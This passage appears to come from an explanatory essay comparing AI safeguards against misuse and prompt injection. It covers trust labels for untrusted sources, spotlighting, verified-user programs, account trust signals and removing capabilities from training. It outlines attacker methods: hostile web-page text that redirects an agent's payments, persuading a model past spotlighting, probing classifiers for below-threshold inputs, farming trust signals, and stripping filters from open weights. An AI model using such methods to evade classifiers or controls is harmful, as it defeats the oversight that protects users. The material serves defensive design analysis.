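label(output) = min(label(input₁), …, label(inputₙ)).

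The system allows sensitive actions only when they are based on material labeled 1. It could show the user a summary of the web page, which is labeled 0, but couldn't use the page to choose who receives a payment. Nothing the attacker writes on the page changes its label.

The main drawback is that untrusted labels spread. If an agent combines ten trusted files with one web page, the result has the label 0, and the user may have to approve every later action that depends on it. Users who see many of these requests may start approving them without reading them. Developers can avoid some of this by processing sources separately, but an agent is often useful because it combines them.

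Source labels can also be wrong, for example when an attacker gets into a colleague's email account or a user pastes text from a website into their own request. And they don't protect against jailbreaks, because in a jailbreak the attacker is the user whose requests the system trusts.

Spotlighting, like the paragraph that Jain, Hartmann and Li added, tells the model which text to trust but relies on the model to comply, so an attacker can still persuade it not to. If separate software checks the label before each action, persuading the model isn't enough for the attack to succeed.

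### Verified users

A company can also base its decision on who is asking. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes two programs for people whose work the classifiers interrupt. The Cyber Verification Program accepts applications from people with a legitimate defensive purpose, and the Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified organizations access to Anthropic's most capable models for internal research. Through the cyber program, organizations that already use Opus 4.8 can get Opus 5 with fewer restrictions, but the program doesn't yet include Opus 5.5.

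Identity is useful because the same text can mean different things from different people. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of harmful security requests and 5% of harmless ones. If 100 of 10,000 requests from unknown users are harmful, it flags 95 harmful requests and 495 harmless ones, so about one flag in six is correct. If only one of 10,000 requests from verified professionals is harmful, it flags about 500 harmless requests and at most one harmful one. The company can reasonably use a higher threshold for flagging verified professionals, which also makes it harder for a third party to block their work with planted text.

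Verification requires applicants to identify themselves and wait for approval, and students, hobbyists and small organizations may find it hard to prove that their work is legitimate. A dishonest employee or someone with a stolen account can also use the relaxed safeguards. Verification establishes who sent a request, but not who wrote the files that come with it. A verified researcher's agent can still read a hostile web page, and a looser classifier may be more likely to let an injection through.

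Anthropic's "account trust signals" could be easier to manipulate than formal verification. The company doesn't explain what the signals are, but if they include an account's past behavior, an attacker can influence them by behaving well for a while. Building many trusted accounts takes time and money, so the signals could still make a large automated search more expensive.

### Removing a capability

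A company can avoid some of these decisions by never giving the model a dangerous ability. Moonshot tried this when it filtered hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. The filtering doubled the model's failure rate on the company's hacking test, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model could still do most of what Moonshot was trying to prevent.

Attackers can probe a classifier's verdicts to find inputs that score below its threshold, but they can't do this with knowledge the model lacks. That knowledge also stays missing when a company publishes the model's weights, whereas anyone who runs the model on their own computer can delete a filter or a steering vector. But they can also train the model on the missing material. Even without retraining, an agent that can search the web may find some of what it needs and use its general programming ability to do the rest.

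Removing a capability from a model affects every user equally, so a security team testing its own network loses the same help as a criminal. Verifying the team's identity can't restore that help unless the company keeps a second model that has the capability. Removal also works best when dangerous knowledge is separate from useful knowledge. In computer security the two overlap heavily, since someone who can find and fix a flaw in a program usually understands how to exploit it.
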